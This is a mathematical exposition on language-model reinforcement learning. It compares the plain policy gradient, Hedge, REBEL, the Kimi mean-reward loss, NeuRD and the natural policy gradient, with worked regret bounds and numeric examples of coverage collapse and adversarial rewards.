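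The shortfalls after the first round now sum to at most $D/\eta$, however long the run is. The expected reward also never falls from one exact update to the next, so the last policy is at least as good as the average one. Huang and colleagues combine these facts into a rate for the policy after $t$ updates:

$$J^\star - J(\pi_{t+1}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\log\big(1/\pi_1(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)\big)\big]}{\eta t} \le \frac{\log \mathcal{C}}{\eta t}$$

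Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the response coverage of the base model $\pi_1$. In the earlier example, where the base model answers one prompt correctly 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time, $\log \mathcal{C}$ is 3.9. With $\eta = 1$, the right-hand bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.05 after 79 updates, and the tighter middle expression guarantees it after 53. The hard prompt affects these bounds much less than it affects the coverage.

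The same inequality holds when rewards change, where it shows that $\pi_{t+1}$ does well on $r_t$. But the learner uses $\pi_{t+1}$ against $r_{t+1}$, and the term $\eta T/8$ accounts for this one-round delay. The appropriate step size therefore differs between the two versions of the title question. A larger $\eta$ always improves the bound when the reward is fixed, but it is risky when rewards may change, because the learner commits to whatever did well most recently.

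### Why the reference has to move

Now suppose the penalty always measures distance from the base model. The exact solution for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_1(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}$. Solving the problem again in the next round gives the same policy.

Take a best response with probability 0.01 and reward 1, give every other response a reward of 0, and let $\eta$ be 4. One exact update multiplies the odds of the best response, which start at 1 to 99, by $e^4 \approx 55$:

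| Exact updates | Best response, fixed reference | Best response, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

With the fixed reference, the learner loses 0.64 in every later round, so its regret is linear in $T$ even on the easiest kind of reward sequence. A weaker penalty, meaning a larger $\eta$, would help. One update with a fixed reference and $\eta = 8$ leads to the same policy as two updates with a moving reference and $\eta = 4$. To reach a probability of 0.99 in this example, a fixed reference needs $\eta \approx 9.2$.

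When the rewards change, weakening the penalty no longer works. Suppose two responses, A and B, start with equal probability. In odd rounds A earns 1 and B earns 0, and in even rounds the rewards are swapped. A learner that keeps a fixed reference and optimizes only for the latest reward will, in every round after the first, favour the response that is about to earn 0. With $\eta = 4$, it gives that response probability 0.98, whereas always choosing A or always choosing B would earn half the maximum total reward.

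The table shows the regret of both methods after 1,000 rounds, on these alternating rewards and on rewards that always favour A. The smaller step size, 0.074, minimizes the Hedge bound for 1,000 rounds.

| Reference | $\eta$ | Regret, alternating rewards | Regret, constant rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4 | 482 | 18 |
| Fixed | 0.074 | 19 | 481 |
| Moving | 4 | 241 | 0.5 |
| Moving | 0.074 | 9 | 10 |

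With a fixed reference, a weak penalty fails on the alternating rewards and a strong one fails on the constant rewards. With a moving reference, the small step size does well on both, with regret within the bound of 18.6. The third row shows that moving the reference isn't enough by itself. With a constant $\eta$, Hedge also has linear regret on the alternating sequence, at a rate close to $\eta/8$ per round when $\eta$ is small, so the second term of the bound can't be improved in general.

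The reference matters because it contains the past rewards. In Hedge, $\pi_t$ already includes the factor $\exp(\eta\sum_{s<t} r_s(y))$, so the learner only has to add the latest reward. Keeping the base model as the reference and maximizing the sum of all rewards so far gives the same policy. Keeping the base model as the reference and maximizing only the latest reward does not, because the earlier rewards are lost.

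A fixed reference can still be useful. If developers want the model to keep its existing behaviour, staying near the base model is part of the goal, so expected reward alone is the wrong measure of success. A fixed reference can also make training faster. A\*-PO, the method in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025), estimates the normalizer for each prompt once, before training, from eight responses of the base model. It then needs only one new response per prompt. After 11 hours of training on competition mathematics with A\*-PO, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 76.2% of the MATH500 test problems. With GRPO, training took 20 hours and the model solved 73.2%.

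They set $\beta$ to 0.001 for this training, so $\eta$ is 1,000. A penalty this weak hardly limits how much the exact optimum can gain on a fixed reward. However, they estimated the normalizer with $\beta = 0.5$, so their loss does not aim at the exact optimum for either value of $\beta$. The result shows that training can do well on a fixed reward without matching Hedge. On the alternating sequence, solving the problem exactly for the latest reward each time with $\eta = 1{,}000$ would do even worse than the setting in the first row of the table.

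A moving reference also makes each round's problem easier for gradient methods. Huang and colleagues simulated a problem with 102 responses, where the best response earns 1 and starts with probability 1/16, and a strong competitor earns 0.8 and starts with probability 1/3. With a fixed reference, they had to set $\eta$ to about 24 to make an expected reward of 0.99 reachable, and gradient ascent then took 7,364 steps to reach it. With $\eta$ at 0.78 and the reference reset every 10 steps, it took 520. An exact solver with the fixed reference would have needed only one round, so the gradient steps caused the slowness.

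### Fitting the update to sampled responses

Applying the Hedge rule directly to a language model is infeasible because it requires reweighting every possible response and summing over all of them to normalize. Practical methods instead train the model to approximate the resulting policy, $\pi_{t+1}$.

One way to approximate the update is gradient ascent on the penalized objective. The formula that proved $\pi_{t+1}$ optimal also shows that a policy that falls short of the optimum by $\delta$ on this objective has a KL divergence of exactly $\eta\delta$ from the Hedge update. Small errors can add up over rounds, but Huang and colleagues prove that the fixed-reward rate still holds if each error is small enough.

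The other way turns the problem into regression. Dividing the logarithmic identity by $\eta$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = r_t(y) - b_t^\star, \qquad b_t^\star = \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_t$$

The left-hand side is something that a language model can compute for any response, since it only needs the response's probability before and after the update. So one can draw responses from $\pi_t$, score them, and adjust the weights until the scaled log-ratio matches the shifted reward:

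$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - r_t(y) + b_t\right)^2\right]$$

When $b_t = b_t^\star$ and $\pi_t$ gives every response positive probability, the loss is zero at the Hedge update and positive everywhere else. The loss has no explicit KL penalty, but the log-ratio, with $\pi_t$ as the reference, has the same effect.

Huang and colleagues trace this form of the loss to Moonshot AI's language models Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2. Both use the latest policy in the denominator, so both have a moving reference. The term $b_t^\star$ is still difficult to compute because it depends on the average of $e^{\eta r_t}$ over all responses. K2's developers replaced it with the average reward of the responses sampled for the prompt. K1.5's developers considered both this shortcut and a direct estimate, the logarithm of the average of $e^{\eta r_t}$ over the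 sample.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, avoid the normalizer altogether. They draw two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt and fit the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their rewards:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')} - \big(r_t(y)-r_t(y')\big)\right)^2$$

Both responses have the same $b_t^\star$, so it cancels. If one response is correct, the other is wrong and $\eta$ is 4, the loss is zero when the model multiplies the odds of the correct response over the wrong one by about 55, as Hedge would. When the loss is zero for every pair, all the log-ratios are right up to a common constant, which normalization fixes, so exact REBEL is Hedge. Gao and colleagues also allow the second response to come from an existing dataset instead of the current policy.

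REBEL is closely related to the natural policy gradient, an older method that measures step size by how much the policy changes. Gao and colleagues show that treating the log-ratio in REBEL's loss as linear in the weights and solving the resulting least-squares problem once gives the natural policy gradient. For a tabular softmax policy, the linear approximation is exact except for the normalizer, which cancels. The natural gradient step then adds $\eta\, r_t(y)$ to each logit, up to a shared constant, so it is also Hedge.

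### What the mean-reward shortcut changes

The average reward always underestimates $b_t^\star$, by at most $\eta/8$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that 10% of responses are correct, with a reward of 1, that the rest have a reward of 0, and that $\eta$ is 4. Then $b_t^\star$ is 0.46, while the average reward is 0.1. If the average replaces $b_t^\star$ in the loss, the target probability of each correct response is $e^{3.6} \approx 37$ times its current probability, and these targets sum to 3.7. Probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so the policy that minimizes the loss can't match all of its targets.

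Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out what the compromise is. With unlimited samples, the minimizer is the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r_t(y) - \frac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_t) - \frac{\lambda\eta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_t), \qquad \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_t) = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-1\right)^2$$

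The last term is an extra penalty that nobody wrote into the loss. It grows with the square of the probability ratios and so discourages large jumps more strongly than KL does. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1, and it depends on how the rewards are distributed under the current policy. Solving their equations for $\eta = 4$ and rewards of 0 or 1 gives the following total probabilities of a correct response after one update:

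| Before the update | Exact Hedge | Mean-reward shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The shortcut is most cautious when correct responses are rare, as on hard prompts early in training.

This caution can be useful with small samples. Suppose $\eta$ is 10 and we draw eight responses, one of them correct. For each wrong response, we estimate $b_t^\star$ from the other seven. The target multiplier for the wrong response's probability is then 0.0003 with the direct estimate and 0.24 with the shortcut. If the correct response had been wrong too, both multipliers would have been 1, so a single lucky draw has a much larger effect on the direct estimate. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Xu and colleagues found the shortcut more stable than the direct estimate and better than GRPO.

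The bias does not by itself ruin the regret bound. Let $w_t(y) = \pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)$ and let $\bar r_t$ be the average reward under $\pi_t$. Xu and colleagues' solution satisfies

$$\log w_t(y) = \eta\,\big(r_t(y)-\bar r_t\big) - c_t\,w_t(y)$$

with $c_t = \lambda\eta^2$. Their upper limit on $\lambda$, together with Hoeffding's lemma, keeps $c_t$ between 0 and $\eta^2/8$. The ratio $w_t(y)$ can't exceed $e^\eta$, because the last term only lowers it. Averaging over the comparator and summing over the rounds as before gives

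$$R_T \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\, e^{\eta}\, T}{8}$$

The only change is the factor $e^\eta$, which is close to 1 at the small step sizes needed for adversarial rewards. In the example with $D = 4.6$ and 10,000 rounds, the best $\eta$ for Hedge is 0.06, and the factor is 1.06. So a learner that minimizes the Kimi loss exactly, with full feedback and a suitably small $\eta$, is still no-regret.

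The drawback of the mean-reward version is clearer in the guarantees that Huang and colleagues prove for a fixed reward, sampled responses and a softmax policy over fixed features. To keep the bias small, this version needs a stronger penalty, with $\eta$ shrinking roughly like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for a target shortfall of $\varepsilon$. The number of gradient steps in its guarantee grows like $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for REBEL when both responses are drawn from the current policy. Estimating the normalizer directly reduces the growth to $\varepsilon^{-3}$, but the number of responses per prompt must then grow like $1/\varepsilon$. These are upper bounds, so they do not show which version is faster in practice.

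### One token at a time

So far each complete response has been one option, as in REBEL and the Kimi loss. One could instead apply Hedge to every choice of token. Let $s$ be the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected reward if the model writes token $a$ next and then continues with its current policy. The two updates are

$$\text{whole response:}\quad \pi_{t+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_t(a\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta r_t(y)}\,\big|\,s,a\big]$$

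$$\text{token by token:}\quad \pi_{t+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_t(a\mid s)\;e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)}$$

The whole-response rule averages the exponential of the reward, while the token-by-token rule takes the exponential of the average reward. They nearly agree for small $\eta$ but not for large $\eta$. Suppose that a model starts its answer with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. After A the reward is always 0.5. After B it is 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the continuation. Both tokens have an expected reward of 0.5, so the token-by-token rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. With $\eta = 4$, the whole-response rule raises the probability of B to 0.79, because it accounts for how the same update improves the continuation after B. The token-by-token rule raises B's probability a round later, once that continuation has improved.

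Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour studied a general form of the token-by-token idea in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009). In a process with fixed dynamics and rewards that may change adversarially, they run a separate no-regret algorithm in every state, with the current $Q$-values as its rewards. Their regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of actions and on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades, but not on the number of states. This matters for language models because every possible beginning of a text is a separate state.

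For responses of at most $H$ tokens, a similar bound follows from two standard facts. The difference in expected reward between the comparator and the learner is a sum over token positions:

$$\sum_y \big(\pi^\star(y)-\pi_t(y)\big)\,r_t(y) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi^\star}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi^\star(a\mid s_h)-\pi_t(a\mid s_h)\big)\,Q_t(s_h,a)\Big]$$

Here $s_h$ is the text before token $h$ when the comparator does the writing. The KL divergence between complete responses splits up in the same way, into the divergences at each token. Applying the Hedge bound at every state and adding up gives

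$$R_T \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta H T}{8}$$

With the best step size, this is $\sqrt{H}$ times the whole-response bound, a factor of about 32 for responses of 1,000 tokens.

The proof needs the adversarial bound at each state even when the grading rule never changes, because $Q_t(s,a)$ depends on how the model will continue. Each update changes the continuation, so the reward for choosing an early token changes too.

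## Does the plain policy gradient inherit the guarantee?

The plain policy gradient is not a no-regret algorithm, even with exact gradients, full feedback and a separate logit for every response. Its update differs from Hedge's by a factor of the response's current probability, so a response that has become rare recovers very slowly. When rewards change, regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds. On a fixed reward, the policy eventually reaches the optimum, but it can take exponentially many steps.

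### The extra factor

Take a single prompt and a tabular softmax policy in which response $y$ has the logit $\theta_t(y)$. Let $\bar r_t = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\,r_t(y)$ be the average reward under the current policy. Raising one logit raises the probability of that response and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial \pi_t(y')}{\partial \theta_t(y)} = \pi_t(y')\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y'=y] - \pi_t(y)\big)$$

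Multiplying by $r_t(y')$ and summing over $y'$ gives the gradient of the expected reward, $\pi_t(y)\,(r_t(y)-\bar r_t)$. In this section $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the strength of any KL penalty. The two updates are

$$\text{plain gradient:}\quad \theta_{t+1}(y) = \theta_t(y) + \eta\,\pi_t(y)\,\big(r_t(y)-\bar r_t\big)$$

$$\text{Hedge:}\quad \theta_{t+1}(y) = \theta_t(y) + \eta\, r_t(y)$$

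Adding a constant to every logit leaves a softmax policy unchanged, so Hedge's update is equivalent to adding $\eta\,(r_t(y)-\bar r_t)$ to each logit. The plain policy gradient update therefore differs from Hedge's only by the factor $\pi_t(y)$.

Hedge depends only on each response's total reward, but the plain gradient also depends on the order in which rewards arrive, because it weights each reward by the response's probability at the time. A reward of 1 has almost no effect if it arrives while the response is improbable.

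With many prompts, the gradient for each logit is also proportional to how often its prompt comes up. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general formula. If a prompt makes up a thousandth of the data, its logits move a thousand times more slowly than they would if it were the only prompt.

The regret proof for gradient descent on convex losses doesn't apply here. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, but as a function of a single logit it is S-shaped and nearly flat at both ends.

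### Two responses

Suppose there are two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the better one has probability $p$. The plain gradient widens the gap between their logits by $2\eta\,p(1-p)$ per step, and Hedge widens it by $\eta$. Let $o = (1-p)/p$ be the initial odds against the better response. Treating the steps as small and integrating, we find that the number of steps until the better response reaches one half is

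$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log o + \frac{o - 1/o}{2}\right) \;\text{ for the plain gradient}, \qquad \frac{\log o}{\eta} \;\text{ for Hedge}$$

| Initial probability | Plain gradient | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $6.6/\eta$ | $2.2/\eta$ |
| 0.01 | $54/\eta$ | $4.6/\eta$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $5{,}009/\eta$ | $9.2/\eta$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $500{,}013/\eta$ | $13.8/\eta$ |

The difference is a factor of three for a response that the base model gives 10% of the time, and a factor of 36,000 for one whose probability has fallen to one in a million. Raising the learning rate does not generally fix this, because a rate high enough to change the probability of a rare response is far too high for the common ones.

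The plain gradient is also slow to finish. By symmetry, going from one half to 0.99 takes as long as going from 0.01 to one half, and after $t$ steps the remaining shortfall is about $1/(2\eta t)$. On a fixed reward, these shortfalls are harmless because they add up to only about $\log T/(2\eta)$. *Improper Reinforcement Learning with Gradient-based Policy Optimization* (2021) proves a similar bound for $M$ options that start equally likely. With exact gradients and $\eta = 0.4$, the shortfall in a one-step problem is at most $5M^2/t$, so fixed-reward regret grows at most logarithmically. However, the $M^2$ factor makes this bound useless when the options are all possible texts.

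### Matching pennies with a switch

The earlier matching-pennies game, in which the opponent switches from heads to tails after 40% of the $T$ rounds, shows the effect of the extra factor when rewards change.

Hennes and colleagues ran both algorithms on this game with full feedback and without sampling or a neural network. They tuned the plain gradient's learning rate separately for each $T$, but its regret still grew roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, which is the order of the best possible worst-case guarantee. Hedge's regret was nearly constant, and a large enough step size keeps it at or below 1 for every $T$.

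They then gave the learner a third option that no sensible player would choose, which was to forfeit the round for a fixed reward of −1. With this option available, the plain gradient's regret grew linearly in $T$, while Hedge's stayed constant.

Hedge does well here despite reacting slowly to the switch. It follows total rewards, so it keeps playing heads until round $0.8T$, when the total for tails overtakes the total for heads. It loses about $0.4T$ between the switch and that round, which cancels the $0.4T$ it won before the switch. It then wins $0.2T$ in the remaining rounds, as much as always playing tails would have earned overall.

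Hennes and colleagues identify two reasons why the plain gradient reacts slowly after the switch. The logit for tails rises slowly because tails has a low probability. The logit for heads falls slowly because the learner still plays heads nearly always, so the average reward is close to −1, only slightly above the reward for heads.

A short calculation, assuming small steps and a large $\eta T$, shows why a useless third option makes such a difference. Before the switch, once heads dominates, the reciprocal of the probability of tails grows by about $4\eta$ per round with two options and about $6\eta$ with the forfeit option added, because the logit for heads then rises at the expense of two bad options. After the switch, the reciprocal shrinks by about $4\eta$ per round in both games. Reversing this growth therefore takes about as many rounds as the growth itself with two options, and about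 one and a half times as many with three.

| | Hedge | Plain gradient, two options | Plain gradient, with forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of tails at the switch | $e^{-0.8\eta T}$ | $1/(1.6\,\eta T)$ | $1/(2.4\,\eta T)$ |
| Rounds from the switch until tails overtakes heads | $0.4T$ | $0.4T$ | $0.6T$ |
| Learner's total reward, up to smaller terms | $0.2T$ | $0.2T$ | $-0.2T$ |
| Regret, up to smaller terms | 0 | 0 | $0.4T$ |

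With the forfeit option, the plain gradient returns to tails only as the game ends. The learning rate cancels out of the last three rows, so choosing $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes Hedge no-regret, does not help. A much smaller rate, proportional to $1/T$, would stop the learner from favoring heads so strongly, but it would also stop it from strongly favoring any action. Regret still grew linearly in the experiment with tuned rates, the best of which was 0.21 for 100 rounds.

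### Skipping the softmax

Hennes and colleagues propose a repair that changes one line of the algorithm. Let $z_\theta(y)$ be the logit that a model with weights $\theta$ computes for response $y$. The plain gradient and their rule, Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), are

$$\text{plain gradient:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\sum_y \pi_t(y)\,\big(r_t(y)-\bar r_t\big)\,\nabla_\theta z_\theta(y)$$

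$$\text{NeuRD:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\sum_y \big(r_t(y)-\bar r_t\big)\,\nabla_\theta z_\theta(y)$$

The new rule differentiates the logits but not the softmax that turns them into probabilities. One can derive it by adding $\eta\,(r_t(y)-\bar r_t)$ to each logit, treating the results as targets, and taking a gradient step on the squared distance between the logits and these targets.

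NeuRD is named after replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. In continuous time, Hedge follows the same equation. With one logit per response, NeuRD is exactly Hedge, so the regret bound from the previous section applies. The logits can drift towards infinity, so Hennes and colleagues suggest blocking any update that would push a logit beyond a set threshold. NeuRD also did better in their tests on poker-like games.

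*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library for learning in games, contrasts NeuRD with an older method that also avoids the factor. The older method does gradient ascent on the probabilities instead of the logits, and after each step it projects the result back to the nearest valid probability distribution. The gradient with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $r_t(y)$, and expected reward is linear in $\pi$, so the convex proof works again. Gradient ascent is therefore compatible with low regret, and the problem comes from applying it through a softmax.

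However, the projected method scales badly with the number of responses. With $N$ responses and rewards between 0 and 1, the gradient can have length $\sqrt{N}$, so the bound from the convex proof is $\sqrt{2NT}$. For 100 responses and 10,000 rounds, this is 1,414, compared with 152 for Hedge from a uniform start. If the possible responses are all texts of even modest length, $N$ is so large that the projected method's bound is useless.

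NeuRD's update sums over every response, so as written it needs full feedback, meaning a reward for every response. If a learner gets feedback only on the responses it samples, its expected update automatically weights each response $y$ by $\pi_t(y)$, because it samples $y$ with that probability.

### Losing the best response on a fixed reward

The plain gradient does better if the reward never changes. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that with exact gradients, a tabular softmax policy and a small enough learning rate, expected reward converges to its maximum, so the average shortfall goes to zero. But the theorem gives no rate, and the paper conjectures that convergence can be exponentially slow.

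Later work confirmed this for problems with many successive decisions. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a case in which the number of steps grows like $S^{2^{cH}}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ is the effective number of decisions and $c$ is a constant. Huang and colleagues show that exponential slowness can occur with a single decision and a good base model. Their example has one prompt and three kinds of response, for a target shortfall $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/64:

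| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | $1-3\varepsilon$ | 1/3 |
| About $1/\varepsilon$ others | 0 | 1/2 in total, split equally |

The response coverage of this base model is 6, so 26 draws have a 99% chance of including the best response. Yet with any learning rate up to 0.2, the plain gradient first makes the best response exponentially rare, while expected reward rises throughout this phase. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

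The collapse begins because the runner-up starts out twice as likely as the best response. Both have nearly the same advantage over the average, but the factor $\pi_t(y)$ makes the runner-up's logit rise about twice as fast. The runner-up then becomes even more likely relative to the best response, so its logit rises faster still.

To see how far this goes, let $w(y) = e^{\theta(y)}$ be the unnormalized weight of a response, with $w(y)$ initially equal to its probability. Suppose for simplicity that the best response and the runner-up earn the same. For small steps, the update then keeps the following difference constant:

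$$\frac{1}{w(\text{best})} - \frac{1}{w(\text{runner-up})} = 6 - 3 = 3$$

So the weight of the best response cannot exceed 1/3, while the runner-up's can grow without limit. If there are many zero-reward responses, each is so improbable that its logit barely moves, and their total weight stays near 1/2. The total probability of the zero-reward responses falls to 1% only when the runner-up's weight reaches about 49. By then expected reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.99, and the probability of the best response has fallen from 1/6 to about 1/150.

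The real difference in reward, $3\varepsilon$, favours the best response. But the update multiplies that response's advantage by its probability, which is now tiny, so recovery takes far longer than the collapse did. Hedge avoids this problem because it multiplies the odds of the best response against the runner-up by $e^{3\varepsilon\eta}$ in every round, so those odds always rise. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that exact Hedge updates on a fixed reward never lower the total probability of the optimal responses.

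Earlier examples of slow convergence involved sampling noise, parameters shared between responses, several successive decisions, or a base model that rarely gave the best response. This example has none of these features.

### Why a KL penalty to the base model does not prevent it

The theorem covers every strength of the penalty on distance from the base model, including zero. There are two reasons why the penalty fails to protect even a response that the base model gives a sixth of the time.

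First, it has to be weak. With a fixed reference, the penalized optimum is the base model $\pi_1(y)$ reweighted by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. A shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ requires the best response to be at least twice as likely as the runner-up. Under the base model it is half as likely, so the penalized optimum must improve these odds at least fourfold:

$$e^{3\varepsilon/\beta} \ge 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta \le \frac{3\varepsilon}{\log 4} \approx 2.2\,\varepsilon$$

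Any stronger penalty would rule out the target accuracy.

Second, the restoring force has the same extra factor as the reward. The penalty replaces $r(y)$ in the gradient with

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_1(y)}$$

and the update still multiplies the result, minus its average, by $\pi_t(y)$. Take $\varepsilon = 0.001$, which limits $\beta$ to about 0.0022. If the best response has fallen to a thousandth of its original probability, the penalty adds only 0.015 to its effective reward, and the update then multiplies by a probability of 1/6,000. The bonus grows with the logarithm of the loss, while the factor shrinks in direct proportion to it.

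Huang and colleagues give explicit constants, so one can calculate the number of steps after which the theorem guarantees that the policy has reached the target and will stay there. The table uses the largest allowed learning rate, 0.2.

| Target shortfall $\varepsilon$ | Coverage climbs to at least | Steps, with any penalty strength | Steps, without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | uninformative | 1 | 16 |
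| 0.001 | 390 | 680 | $4\times10^{25}$ |
| 0.0001 | $10^{10}$ | $6\times10^{10}$ | $10^{270}$ |

The penalty does help. The lower bound on the number of steps grows like $e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ with a penalty and like $e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$ without one. The true numbers may be larger, but at a target of 0.01 the theorem has no practical use.

The loss in reward is also small in this example. A learner that always gives the runner-up loses $3\varepsilon$ per round, or 0.003 in the second row. A bigger gap between the two responses makes the loss larger but the plateau shorter. In the simulation from the previous section, the gap was 0.2 and the plain gradient still needed thousands of steps. Losing the best response itself is more serious, because if the reward later changed so that the runner-up became worthless, the learner would have to recover the best response from a very low probability,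 as in matching pennies.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* analyses a penalty that measures the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging the log-ratio over a uniform distribution instead of over the current policy. With $N$ responses and penalty strength $\lambda$, it adds $\lambda\,(1/N - \pi_t(y))$ to the gradient for each logit, and this term doesn't vanish as $\pi_t(y)$ goes to zero. The paper proves that the number of gradient steps needed then grows only polynomially, like $N^2/\varepsilon^2$ for a one-step problem. That is still far too many if $N$ counts all possible texts.

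Huang and colleagues study the moving reference from the previous section as a remedy. It allows a strong penalty without limiting the final reward.

### The natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient removes the factor by rescaling the gradient. Sham Kakade introduced it in 2001. Its central object is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the policy:

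$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\Big], \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,F(\theta_t)^{\dagger}\,\nabla J(\theta_t)$$

The dagger denotes a pseudoinverse, used because $F$ is not invertible. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so $F$ maps that change to zero.

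For one prompt and a tabular policy we can work out the update by hand. Multiplying a vector $w$ by $F$ gives

$$(Fw)(y) = \pi_t(y)\,\big(w(y) - \bar w\big), \qquad \bar w = \sum_{y'}\pi_t(y')\,w(y')$$

If $w$ is the reward $r_t$, the right-hand side is the plain gradient. Undoing the multiplication therefore turns the plain gradient back into $r_t$, up to a shared constant, which gives the Hedge update. With many prompts, each prompt's frequency cancels in the same way, so the policy no longer learns more slowly on rare prompts. NeuRD applies the same correction only at the softmax and uses ordinary gradients for the rest of the network.

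The natural gradient uses the Hedge update and regains its guarantees. On a fixed reward, *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that the natural gradient's shortfall shrinks geometrically for any constant step size, whereas the plain gradient's shrinks only like $1/t$, even with two responses. For changing rewards, *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) analyses the natural gradient in multi-step problems where an adversary fixes the whole sequence of reward functions in advance. The Hedge bound from the previous section applies to the underlying update, so $\eta$ must again shrink as $T$ grows for that bound to be sublinear.

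Computing the natural gradient for a language model is another matter. $F$ has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. There are several ways to avoid building it:

- **Conjugate gradients.** *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that one can solve $F w = \nabla J$ iteratively without ever forming $F$. Each iteration requires only the product of $F$ with a vector.
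- **A rank-one approximation.** *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (2026) uses a matrix simple enough to invert with a formula. On simulated control tasks, the method learned faster than the plain gradient and than trust-region methods that use conjugate gradients. These tasks are far smaller than language-model training.
- **Regression.** The natural gradient is also the $w$ that minimizes the average squared difference between $w\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ and the advantage $r_t(y)-\bar r_t$, over responses from the current policy. This is the least-squares problem behind REBEL's link to the natural gradient.

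The factor $\pi_t(y)$ returns in the regression, where it weights each response's squared error. The exact solution still gives rare responses their full advantage, but an approximate solution may not. An error on a response with probability $10^{-6}$ adds only a millionth of its square to the loss, so a fit can have a very low loss and still be badly wrong about the responses whose probability most needs to recover.

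Theoretical work often sets the problem aside. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), for example, allows for noise in the reward gradient but assumes the Fisher matrix is exact.

For a tabular policy, no matrix is necessary because the update formula is already known, but the formula requires the reward of every response. If the learner draws a single response $y$ and applies the natural gradient to the resulting estimate, the logit of $y$ rises by $\eta\,r_t(y)/\pi_t(y)$ and the others don't change, again up to a shared constant. The average of this update over draws is exactly the Hedge update. But when the learner draws a response with probability $10^{-6}$ and reward 1, its logit jumps by a million times $\eta$. The plain gradient never makes such jumps, so removing its extra factor under sampled feedback avoids slow recovery but adds noise.

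## What does learning from sampled responses cost?

A learner that sees only the rewards of the responses it samples can still be no-regret, but its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of possible responses, which makes the bound useless for text. REINFORCE takes smaller steps and has no such guarantee. With a fixed reward, it still eventually finds the best response, though unlucky early samples can delay this beyond the end of any given run. In language-model training, the most visible drawback is that the model learns nothing from a prompt when all of its sampled responses earn the same score.

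### Dividing by the probability

Hedge needs the reward of every response. Exp3, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995, fills in the missing rewards with estimates. It is easiest to write with losses, $\ell_t(y) = 1 - r_t(y)$. After drawing the response $y_t$, the learner sets

$$\hat\ell_t(y) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(y)/\pi_t(y) & \text{if } y = y_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

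and applies the Hedge rule with $-\hat\ell_t$ as the reward. This is the same division as in the sampled natural gradient step, so the expected change in each logit is again Hedge's.

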